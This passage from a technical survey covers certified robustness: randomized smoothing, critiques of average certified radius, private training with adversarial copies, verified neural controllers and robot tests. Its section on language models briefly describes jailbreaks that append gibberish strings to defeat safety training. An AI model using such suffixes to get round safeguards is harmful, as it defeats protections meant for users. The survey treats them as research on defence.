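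SmoothAdv can do better than its row shows. One network in the original paper, trained at σ = 0.5 with attacks of radius 2, certified 38% at radius 1.0 and 22% at 1.75. This is about as good as CAT-RS, though the network's clean accuracy was 57%. Its average certified radius, the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, is roughly 0.72, which would put SmoothAdv level with consistency regularisation. An attack-free penalty can therefore match adversarial training here, and part of the reported progress since 2019 may come from training settings.

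### The trouble with average certified radius

The average certified radius is the mean of the certified radii across images, with misclassified images counted as zero. After 2020 it became the usual way to rank training methods. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, surveyed 13 papers from major conferences and found that seven claimed the best result based on this metric without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

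They object that the metric rewards making easy images easier. At σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7 to an image's radius. Raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 on a hard image adds about the same amount, and raising it from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing.

Average certified radius can rank a useless classifier above an accurate one. Suppose a data set has two equally common classes. One classifier always gives the same label, so it is wrong on half the inputs but has p_A = 1 everywhere. Another is right on every input with p_A = 0.9. At σ = 1 with 100 noise samples, the accurate classifier has the higher average radius, at 0.756 versus 0.750. With 200 samples, the constant classifier has the higher average radius, at 0.913 versus 0.909, and with the usual 100,000 the values are about 1.9 and 1.3. Sun and colleagues prove that a constant classifier's average radius grows without limit as the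 number of samples grows.

A few CIFAR-10 runs in the SmoothAdv experiments seem to have accidentally produced networks that label every image the same. Their certified accuracy was 10% at every radius that σ allowed, which is what such a network would get. At radius 2.25, no network trained with noise augmentation alone reached 10%.

Sun and colleagues checked whether real training methods share the bias. On CIFAR-10, the methods with high average radii produced more images with p_A near 1 than noise training did, but also more with p_A near 0. They also used gradient length to compare how strongly each method trains on easy images (p_A above one half) and hard ones. The ratio of easy to hard was 0.45 for noise training alone, 1.00 for SmoothAdv and 4.28 for CAT-RS. A face recognition system trained this way could have a high average radius and still fail to recognize some people.

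To reinforce this point, they built a method that openly favours easy images. It discards hard training images after a warm-up, shows images with large radii more often, and uses PGD to rotate each noise sample, without changing its length, towards a direction that causes an error. On CIFAR-10, the method reached an average radius of 0.760 at σ = 0.5 and 0.844 at σ = 1, ahead of CAT-RS at both. On ImageNet, it achieved 85% to 97% of the improvement that earlier methods had made over noise training. The attack on the noise contributed more than any other single component at σ = 0.25 and 0.5, so adversarial search still helps even in this method.

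Discarding hard images during training, used alone at σ = 0.25, raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.0% to 53.7% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged (81.2% against 81.3%). Ignoring hard images in training evidently doesn't always make the model less accurate on them at test time.

### Reading the gains again

The main results for SmoothAdv were certified accuracies at fixed radii, so they don't depend on the disputed average. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting results this way, with the best σ chosen for each radius. But they also trained a stronger baseline that, like the newer methods, uses four noisy copies of each image per step. The table applies their recommendation to their CIFAR-10 results for σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

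| ℓ2 radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone, four copies | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 73.4% | 65.6% | 57.0% | 33.7% | 24.0% | 18.4% |
| MACER | 78.7% | 68.3% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 23.8% | 18.6% |
| CAT-RS | 76.3% | 68.1% | 58.8% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 19.3% |

SmoothAdv's lead at radius 0.5 falls from 15 points to 7, and its lead at radius 0.25 disappears. On clean images, its previously small deficit grows to almost 8 points. About half of the original gain at radius 0.5 may therefore have come from a weak baseline.

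SmoothAdv keeps more of its gain at larger radii. Its lead is 10 points at radius 1.0 and 11 at radius 1.5, down from 16 at both, mostly because this table has only one SmoothAdv network for each σ. At radius 2.0 its lead is 12 points, up from 11. Sun and colleagues agree that the field has made real progress at large radii. However, the images certified at those radii tend to be ones that were already fairly easy, since certifying an image at radius 2 with σ = 1 takes a p_A of about 0.98. A constant classifier would score 10% in every column. At radius 2.0, noise training scores below that and SmoothAdv scores 8 points above it.

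Under randomized smoothing, adversarial training raises certified accuracy at moderate and large radii, but it makes the smoothed classifier fail on some images that it would otherwise have classified correctly by a small margin. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the size of the attacks the classifier needs to resist.

### Diffusion models and results in 2025 and 2026

At small radii, the best approach now involves no adversarial training at all. Denoised smoothing puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier:

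f(x + δ) = classifier(denoise(x + δ))

The denoiser counts as part of the base classifier, so the certificate holds as before. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, suit this task because they learn to remove the same kind of Gaussian noise. In 2023, Carlini and others combined a diffusion model and a classifier, both off the shelf, using a single denoising step. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, credit diffusion denoising with the best certified accuracy at small radii.

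This makes sense because a small radius needs only a modest majority, so p_A depends mainly on how well the classifier recognises the image through the noise. A good denoiser improves this without losing accuracy on hard images. The result doesn't show what would happen if someone trained the classifier behind the denoiser adversarially.

Sun and colleagues use diffusion denoising to address a different problem, the use of a single σ for every image. One smoothed model selects σ for the input, and a second classifies the input with that σ. The selection must also be robust, because an attacker who could change σ could change the predicted label. The certified radius is therefore the smaller of the radius within which the selected σ stays the same and the radius within which the label does. The failure probabilities of the two stages add up, so each stage gets half of α.

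This method needs about 60% more computation at test time than ordinary smoothing. On CIFAR-10, it improved certified accuracy over earlier methods with input-dependent noise by a relative 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0. On ImageNet, the gains were 8.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.1% at 1.0.

Plain noise training is also still used. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) trains its CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 smoothing baselines with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.25) and certifies them at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. Going by the stronger baseline's figures, SmoothAdv would have offered no advantage at that radius.

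Other recent work aims to reduce the computation needed for sampling. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly, then calibrates its predictions once so that the resulting radii are valid with high probability. Such calibration usually gives a guarantee on average over inputs, which is weaker than a guarantee for each input.

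## Adversarial examples in differentially private training

Randomized smoothing adds noise to a model's inputs so that small changes do not alter its answers. Differentially private training adds noise to the gradients instead, so that the trained model reveals little about any one training example. A hospital might want both protections for a model trained on patients' scans. Adversarial training can work against the privacy protection because it makes a model depend more on its training data.

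In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested six robust training methods with membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a given example was in the training set. Three of the methods were based on adversarial attacks and three on provable bounds, including IBP. All six made membership easier to infer. The attacker's advantage, defined as twice the amount by which its accuracy exceeds random guessing, rose to as much as 3.5 times its level under ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 times on a set of face photographs.

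Adversarial training makes it easier to infer whether an image was in the training set, partly because it widens the gap between training and test accuracy. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 99% of training images and 87% of test images correctly, compared with 100% and 95% for an ordinary network. An attacker who guesses that every correctly classified image was in the training set therefore has an advantage (true positive rate minus false positive rate) of 12 points against the robust network and 5 against the ordinary one. Robust overfitting widens the gap further on adversarially perturbed images, and Song and colleagues designed an inference attack that uses the model's predictions on these images.

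### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one example, and let S be any set of possible trained models. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, give the standard definition. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

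P(A(D) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) in S) + δ

Here ε is a privacy budget, not the radius of an attack. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. With ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, an outcome that has a 1% chance without a patient's scan can have at most a 20.1% chance with it.

DP-SGD is the most common way to train a neural network with this guarantee. Google and Meta both use it, according to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026). Each step changes ordinary SGD as follows:

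1. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
2. Shorten any gradient longer than a chosen bound C to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρC, and divide by the batch size.
4. Update the weights with the result.

Clipping limits the shift that one example can cause in the sum to at most C, and the noise hides a shift of that size. Every step uses some of the privacy budget, so a program called a privacy accountant tracks the total, and training must stop when the budget runs out.

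### Averaging the copies before clipping

Adversarial training may use K altered copies of each example as well as the original. If DP-SGD clipped the gradient of each version separately to norm C, one example could shift the summed gradient by up to (K + 1)C. Keeping the same privacy guarantee would then require K + 1 times as much noise.

De and colleagues avoid this by averaging the gradients of all the copies before clipping, a technique they introduced for ordinary data augmentation. With the original as copy 0, the contribution of example i becomes

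clip_C((1/(K + 1)) · Σ ∇_θ L(f(x_i^j), t_i)), summed over j from 0 to K

For example, suppose the clipping threshold C is 1, the original's gradient is (0.3, 0.4) and its adversarial copy's is (1.2, 1.6). Clipping them separately gives (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8), whose sum has length 1.5. The sum of two clipped gradients can have length up to 2. Averaging the gradients before clipping gives (0.75, 1), which clipping shortens to (0.6, 0.8), with length 1. As *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) explains, with averaging each example still affects only one clipped gradient per batch, so the privacy analysis does not change.

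The argument also holds for adversarial copies, because an attack on x_i uses only x_i, its label and the current weights, and the accountant's guarantee already covers the weights at every step. The copy therefore adds no information about any other example. Batch normalisation would break this argument, because it makes each image's output depend on the rest of the batch. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) warns that batch normalisation can invalidate the guarantee even without adversarial copies.

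Clipping may also remove some of the benefit of adversarial training. In the earlier example of one step on a linear model, most of the advantage came from the gradient being longer at the attacked input (0.58) than at the clean one (0.38). Clipping with C = 0.1 would shorten both gradients to length 0.1, leaving only their difference in direction.

### StoBatch

Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, took a different route. Their method, StoBatch, adds noise to the data instead of the gradients. It uses an autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress an input and reconstruct it:

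1. Add Laplace noise to every training image before training begins, and divide the noisy images into fixed batches that do not overlap.
2. Train the autoencoder on the noisy images, with more noise in its hidden layer, and pass that layer's output to a classifier.
3. Attack noisy images from a second batch, using the model's own predicted labels so that the attack does not leak the true ones.
4. Train the classifier on the loss for the first batch plus ξ times the loss for the attacked batch, with extra noise to protect the labels.

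Under differential privacy's post-processing rule, further computation on a private result cannot weaken the privacy guarantee unless it uses the original data again. Creating adversarial examples from images that are already private should therefore cause no additional privacy loss. Phan and colleagues also argue that the total privacy loss does not grow with the number of training steps, because each image stays in one batch and keeps the same noise.

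The noise also provides a robustness certificate, based on an earlier method called PixelDP, which applies the definition of differential privacy to the pixels of one image instead of the examples in a training set. If the noise gives a budget of ε_r for any allowed change to the image, no class's average score can change by more than a factor of e^(ε_r). No allowed change can then alter the prediction if the top class's average score is more than e^(2ε_r) times that of every other class. With ε_r = 0.5, that factor is 2.72, so scores of 0.75 and 0.25 are enough to certify the prediction. As with randomized smoothing, the certificate is probabilistic because StoBatch estimates the averages by sampling.

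Phan and colleagues claim both differential privacy and certified robustness, but the privacy claim looks doubtful. As printed, their algorithm draws one noise vector and adds it to every image. Anyone who knew one training image and saw the noisy batch could work out the noise and subtract it from the other images. Drawing separate noise for each image would not be enough, because their stated privacy budget for the noisy images matches the usual Laplace formula only if two images differ by at most 1 in total across all their pixels. On their scale from −1 to 1, two CIFAR-10 images can differ by as much as 6,144.

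The robustness results are also hard to reconcile with other work. On CIFAR-10, StoBatch averaged 42.59% certified accuracy over ℓ∞ radii equivalent to 6/255 through 64/255 on the usual scale, compared with 19.58% for SecureSGD, an earlier private method. In the benchmarks described earlier, even without privacy, the best certified accuracy at 8/255 was about 40%, and IBP certified only 16.56% of images at 24/255.

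### DP-CERT

*Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a much simpler method, DP-CERT, which keeps DP-SGD but averages the gradients of each training example and its augmented copies before clipping. The copies contain either Gaussian noise or the perturbations that SmoothAdv finds by attacking the smoothed classifier. Randomized smoothing then certifies the trained model's robustness. This does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because post-processing preserves differential privacy.

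All their private models had ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), they trained four-layer convolutional networks from scratch with two copies per image. For CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned a small vision transformer with one copy per image. The transformer was pretrained on ImageNet, so the privacy guarantee covers only the CIFAR-10 images. The table shows certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, where σ is the smoothing noise.

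| Dataset and σ | DP-SGD alone | Gaussian copies | Adversarial copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.25 | 88.3% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| MNIST, 0.5 | 50.0% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| MNIST, 1.0 | 10.4% | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 53.2% | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.5 | 29.8% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1.0 | 13.5% | 65.4% | 64.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 3.3% | 41.8% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 9.8% | 35.5% | 31.9% |
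| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 5.9% | 25.4% | 21.0% |

Either kind of copy greatly improves on DP-SGD alone. Most of this gain comes from training on noisy inputs, which any base classifier for smoothing needs. An ordinary network trained without privacy or noisy inputs also did badly on CIFAR-10, with 9.5% certified accuracy at σ = 0.25. On MNIST at the same σ, it certified fewer images than DP-SGD (83.6% against 88.3%), which weakens the claim that privacy always harms robustness. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves that privacy noise worsens an upper bound on the loss under attack, but a worse bound does not mean that the loss itself is higher. Wu and colleagues did not include a non-private network trained on noisy copies, so their table does not show how much privacy reduces certified accuracy.

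The choice between Gaussian and adversarial copies matters much less. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they differ by at most 0.7 points. On CIFAR-10, adversarial copies are 2.5 points ahead at σ = 0.25, but 3.6 points behind at σ = 0.5 and 4.4 behind at σ = 1.0. For a radius of 0.25, one would choose σ = 0.25, where adversarial copies do better. Larger values of σ are meant for larger radii, where Gaussian copies also seem to do better on CIFAR-10. At σ = 1.0, their average certified radius is 0.299, compared with 0.237 for adversarial copies, although that metric can favour models that do well only on easy images.

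Wu and colleagues recommend against adversarial copies in private training because the copies add a lot of computation for similar results. DP-SGD already needs a separate gradient for every example, so each extra copy adds substantial computation, and an attack adds several more passes through the network. They recommend Gaussian copies for training from scratch and Gaussian copies with a TRADES-like penalty for fine-tuning. The penalty discourages differences between the predictions for the original example and its noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 points and lowered certified accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

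The advice makes sense as a way to save computation, but the experiments did not test SmoothAdv under the conditions that favor it most. In non-private training, SmoothAdv's advantage appeared only at radii above 0.25, and it worked better with several noise samples. DP-CERT's attack averages over K samples, but K was 1 for CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues also used the default settings from the original SmoothAdv work, which may not suit DP-SGD.

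They also compared DP-CERT with published results for earlier private methods on CIFAR-10. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.7, DP-CERT far outperformed TransDenoiser, the strongest of them, although the two used different pre-trained networks. SecureSGD came second among the earlier methods, ahead of StoBatch, which is another reason to doubt the large lead that Phan and colleagues reported for StoBatch over SecureSGD.

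### Whether to keep the original inputs

DP-CERT trains on the original image alongside its altered copies, and Wu and colleagues state that this improved robust accuracy. Their published ablation on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST offers little support for that, because certified accuracy stayed largely the same whether they replaced each original with a single noisy version or kept it and added two or more copies. They recommend using few copies to save computation and preserve more clean accuracy.

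The ablation used Gaussian noise, so it does not show whether an adversarial copy could replace the original image equally well. The original image can help the network learn to recognize the classes, but it does not directly train it for the noisy images used in certification.

### What three datasets and one privacy level can establish

The experiments show that a model can have both a useful privacy guarantee and useful certificates, and that noisy copies help in all nine settings. They cannot show how the choice of copy depends on the privacy budget. A stricter budget means noisier gradients or fewer training steps, which could hide any benefit from a better attack, while a looser budget brings training closer to the non-private case, where the attack has clearer benefits.

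The reversal on CIFAR-10 is also hard to explain from these results. The CIFAR-10 experiments were the only ones to use colour photographs, a transformer, pre-training and a single copy of each image, and any of these could be responsible. The differences are only a few points, and the results have no error bars. Medical images are another unknown. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) finds that medical researchers rarely use data augmentation of any kind with DP-SGD, and that nobody has tested it systematically.

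### Related work in 2026

Two papers from 2026 build on the same ideas, though neither repeats the comparison between Gaussian and adversarial copies under DP-SGD. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses DP-SGD to certify predictions against an attacker who tampers with both the training data and the test input. Because DP-SGD limits the influence of each example, adding or removing a few examples can only slightly change the share of trained models that predict a given class. Gaussian noise at test time similarly limits the effect of changes to the input. The method combines the two limits into one certificate and needs no adversarial copies, but estimating the share of models that predict each class requires training many models.

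Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, use PixelDP, which does not protect the training data. They add noise just after the layer that turns image patches into vectors, and compare adversarial training with a control that has the same settings except for the attack. Adversarial training raised certified accuracy at the positive radii they tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, although each result comes from a single run.

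A network trained on SVHN with both noise and attacks from the start gave every image the most common label. Yan and colleagues fixed this by training with noise first and adding attacks afterwards. The same schedule might help with DP-SGD, where noisy gradients also slow the early stages of learning.

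## Evidence from control systems and language models

An image certificate covers a small neighbourhood of one image. For neural networks that control robots and drones, engineers often want a certificate that covers a whole region of states, meaning a proof that the controller is stable there. One way to get this proof starts with adversarial training, in which an attack finds states where the controller breaks a stability condition and training corrects the controller's behaviour at those states. A verifier then tries to prove that no such states remain in the region.

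### Training controllers on counterexamples

The state of a pendulum is its angle and its speed. At each time step, the controller reads the state and sets a torque, and physics determines the next state. To prove that the pendulum always settles upright, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, a kind of energy measure that is zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require V to fall by at least a fixed share κ:

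V(x_(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x_t)

The certified region S contains every state in a chosen box B where V is below a threshold ρ. From any state in S, the next state must also lie in B, so the system can never leave S.

Suppose each step multiplies a two-dimensional state by 0.9, so that V, the squared distance from the origin, falls by 19% per step. If B is the square from −1 to 1, the certified region S can be the whole square, with area 4. Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout B but could certify only the largest disc inside it, with area 3.14. For a six-dimensional drone model, PGD always found violations of this requirement during training. Yang and colleagues dropped the requirement outside S, and the drone model became trainable.

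Their method trains the controller and V together:

1. Run PGD from random states in B to maximise the violation, which is positive only at states in S that break the condition.
2. Add the resulting states to a stored set of counterexamples.
3. Lower the violation at all the stored states by gradient descent. Extra loss terms enlarge S and penalise large weights.
4. Repeat, starting with a small box and gradually enlarging it.
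5. After training, use α,β-CROWN to find the largest ρ for which it can prove the condition.

Earlier versions of this loop used slow exact solvers to find counterexamples. Yang and colleagues found that PGD was good enough for this step, so the verifier has to run only after training. The weight penalty is an L1 term, a type of penalty that also made image classifiers much easier to verify.

In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) also put provable bounds into the training loss. They divide B into small boxes, compute an upper bound on the violation in each, and train to push the bounds below zero. After every epoch, they split the boxes whose bounds are still positive. A PGD term with a weight of only 0.0001 helps remove most counterexamples early, so that training on the bounds only has to remove the rest.

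The table compares the two methods. Region sizes are volumes in each system's own units, so they can be compared only within a row. The share column shows the volume of Shi and colleagues' region divided by the volume of their box.

| System and state dimensions | Region, Yang | Region, Shi | Share of box, Shi | Verification, Yang | Verification, Shi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 | 239 | 505 | 88% | 33 s | 1.8 s |
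| Path tracking, 2 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 58% | 39 s | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only, 4 | 6.26 | 12.2 | 52% | 94 s | 5.3 s |
| Drone, 6 | 3.29 | 54.4 | 1% | 1.1 h | 49 s |
| Drone with lidar, 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 8.9 h | 0.8 h |

Training on bounds gave larger regions and faster proofs on every system. The proofs were faster partly because the verifier was given the boxes already split during training. Without those boxes, the proof for the eight-dimensional system did not finish in 12 hours. Training on bounds was quicker for the two-dimensional systems but slower for the others. For the six-dimensional drone, training and verification together took 1.51 hours, compared with 1.24 hours for Yang and colleagues.

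The shares fall steeply with dimension, though geometry accounts for some of this. The largest ellipsoid that fits inside a box fills 79% of it in two dimensions but only 1.6% in eight.

### Why low dimension helps

The verifier splits the state space instead of splitting on unstable ReLUs. Cutting each dimension into ten pieces gives 100 boxes in two dimensions and 100 million in eight. For a CIFAR-10 image, it would give 10³⁰⁷². In Shi and colleagues' experiments, α,β-CROWN examined 12 boxes for the easiest pendulum and 2.7 billion for the drone with lidar. The controllers are also tiny, with eight neurons in each hidden layer.

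Larger networks are hard to verify even for systems with few dimensions. *Hyperlyve* (2026) describes a specialised verifier that proved an 80-neuron Lyapunov network valid in 1,519 seconds, while α,β-CROWN had neither proved nor disproved any of the required properties after two hours.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, tested systems with up to 12 dimensions. They worked in continuous time, where verification is harder because the verifier has to bound the product of V's gradient and the system's motion. A four-dimensional cart and pole took 21 hours to verify. For three six-dimensional systems, they relied mainly on strong PGD attacks, which found no violations. For a 12-dimensional drone, longer attacks often still found violations, even though more than a million simulated flights from inside the region all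 converged.

Their ablation on the cart and pole isolates the effect of training on counterexamples. After a first stage that shaped the controller and V without counterexamples, every network passed the simulation test, but none passed the PGD test or formal verification. Adding the counterexample stage raised the success rate to 100% on all three tests. Training on counterexamples without the first stage gave 0% on all three, because the attack produced violations faster than training could remove them. In this setting, adversarial training made certification possible, provided that the controller already nearly worked.

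These proofs apply to the equations that describe the system, so they may not hold for a real drone with a worn motor. They also depend on correct code. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier project had verified too small a region for a six-dimensional aircraft model because its code used the smallest coordinate instead of the largest. After the correction, training no longer succeeded.

### Robots that follow people

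A controller can have a valid safety proof and still perform badly. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network reads hand gestures from a camera to switch the robot on and off. Another maps 541 lidar distances to one of seven movement commands.

The camera network was trained on FGSM examples, and the lidar network was trained with IBP on sets of scans that show an obstacle within 20 cm in front of the robot. The lidar network had to be provably unable to choose a forward movement for any scan in these sets, which grew from safety level 1 to level 3. Each network was then tested in seven scenarios, such as driving through a gate or along a narrow hallway.

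| Network and training | Validation accuracy | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, ordinary | 98.4% | 2 misread gestures |
| Camera, FGSM at 1/255 | 92.8% | 2 misread gestures |
| Camera, FGSM at 2/255 | 71.9% | 18 misread gestures |
| Lidar, ordinary | 84.7% | 7 of 7 scenarios completed |
| Lidar, safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Lidar, safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Lidar, safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

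The guarantee ruled out a real danger, since an attack could make the ordinary lidar network drive forward with a large object 10 cm in front of it, while the certified networks were immune. But the certified networks failed at ordinary driving. At levels 1 and 2, they failed only while moving forward, in situations close to the forbidden ones. Lechner and colleagues call these conditional errors because they are concentrated in one part of the input space. The camera network's mistakes were spread across all the scenarios, and the researchers interpret them as transient errors, meaning isolated wrong answers among correct ones. They also define systematic errors, which affect every input.

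Their theorem that such training tends to cause conditional errors adds little. It assumes that the average training loss is at least as high as the limit enforced inside the safety sets, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The robot results are better evidence, although seven scenarios is a small test. The camera experiment was also a hard case for adversarial training, because only the last few layers could change. At 2/255, the network failed to learn the task even on its training images, classifying only 32.5% of them correctly under attack.

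A year later, in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested 456 models with larger networks and newer training methods. In a driving simulator, larger networks coped better with strong adversarial training, but no adversarially trained model could handle autumn and night conditions, which were missing from the training data. Ordinary training gave the best driving overall. For the lidar task, a network 16 times as large reached 78.7% validation accuracy at safety level 1. This is below the 80% they consider necessary on the real robot, but the gap is smaller than the variation between runs.

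Their gesture results don't all fit their conclusion that the loss of accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. The largest vision transformer had 85.9% test accuracy after ordinary training and 20.8% accuracy under attack at 8/255. Adversarial training that also perturbed the weights raised these to 88.9% and 89.7%. A smaller transformer with ordinary training reached 94.1% on the test images, so robustness still reduced accuracy by about five points, but that is far from a net loss.

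More recent work in simulation is more favourable. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) found that a fixed schedule of increasing attacks damaged normal performance, while a schedule that adapted to the controller's performance largely preserved it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists many adversarial defences for robot control, most of them tested in the physics simulator MuJoCo. These results concern performance under the attacks tried, so they don't show whether the controllers became easier to certify.

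Adding noise is an alternative to training on attacks. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, averaged a model's forecasts of a car's path over 20 noisy copies of the car's past movements. On roundabout data, an attack that shifted the past path by up to 0.25 m raised one model's average error from 0.12 m to 4.99 m. When the model was both trained and used with noise, the error under attack was 0.49 m, but the error without an attack tripled to 0.38 m.

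### Language models

Language models are vulnerable too. Mangal and colleagues cite attacks in which adding a string of gibberish to a request makes a model produce output that its safety training should prevent. They argue that greater scale alone does not make models robust.

The perturbation set is harder to define for text than for images. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. PGD can't take small steps between tokens, but it can shift their embeddings. Adversarial training in embedding space trains the model to keep behaving well on these shifted embeddings, most of which don't correspond to any actual text.

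A certificate at radius r in embedding space would cover a word substitution only if the new word's embedding lies within r of the old one. With r = 0.5, it would cover a synonym at distance 0.4 but not one at 0.9. It would not cover an added string, because adding tokens changes the number of vectors. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so no verifier can check them one by one.

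A certificate can instead cover a fixed list of substitutions. If each of ten words has five allowed replacements, the sentence has about 60 million versions, and a box around the possible embeddings contains them all. IBP can then bound the output over that box, as Huang and colleagues did for symbol substitutions in 2019. Randomized smoothing can also work on text, by taking a vote among the model's predictions on randomly altered copies.

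A certificate for a language model would also have to specify which changes in the output matter, because the model can phrase the same refusal in many ways. This is clear for a classifier, which outputs a single label. Certifying a separate classifier that labels requests as harmful or harmless is therefore simpler, but that proof covers only the classifier.

The adversarially trained text classifiers in the 2026 verification competition had only 128 hidden neurons each, far fewer than a modern language model has. Neither the competition nor the film-review experiments with Danskin's Descent Direction measured how adversarial training changes the certified rate, so they don't show whether it makes a language model easier or harder to certify. The image results give reason to doubt that today's deterministic verifiers could handle a language model, since these verifiers already run out of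 time on adversarially trained networks with seven layers.

### What small-perturbation certificates are worth

Even a perfect certificate proves only that the answer stays the same near the input the model received. *Position* argues that this is not enough for security, because the received input may already be an attacked one. Suppose a classifier has its boundary at 0 and the original input is 1. An attacker who can move the input by 1.5 sends −0.5. The classifier gives the wrong answer, and a verifier can correctly certify that answer at a radius of 0.4.

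The problem disappears if the certified radius is at least as large as the attacker's limit. The original input then lies inside the certified neighbourhood of the altered one, so the model gives both the same answer. Mangal and colleagues describe systems that check this for every input and reject those that fail. In the example, a system that required a radius of 1.5 would reject −0.5. It would also reject the unaltered input 1, so protection against strong attackers can make a model reject many legitimate inputs.

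This defence still needs a known limit on the attacker. *Position* notes that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotated or shifted images, and that people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections. Mangal and colleagues agree that real attackers need not respect such limits, but they defend small-perturbation robustness as a minimum requirement because nobody has a formal definition of "looks the same to a person", and a model that fails on invisible changes is unlikely to be safe against visible ones. A certificate also covers future attacks, provided they stay within its perturbation set.

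Publishing certificates can help an attacker. A certified radius shows where no successful attack exists, so the attacker can skip that area and search further out. *Position* therefore recommends showing certificates only to trusted users. That is sensible for a deployed system, but publishing a certificate doesn't weaken the proof, since an attacker who knows the radius still can't succeed inside it.

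Mangal and colleagues also argue that, in theory, a model can be accurate, robust and efficient to certify, as long as inputs from different classes are far enough apart. Training may not find such a model, however, and on CIFAR-10 the certified networks remain well behind in clean accuracy.

They acknowledge that relatively little work has explored whether a more robust model makes the whole system safer. They cite formal analyses of vision-based machines in which a more robust vision model did improve the safety of the whole machine. In contrast, the lidar robot's certificate ruled out one kind of collision but left the robot unable to get down a hallway. The stability proofs for drones and pendulums avoid much of this problem because they cover the behaviour that the engineers want, from every starting state in the region.
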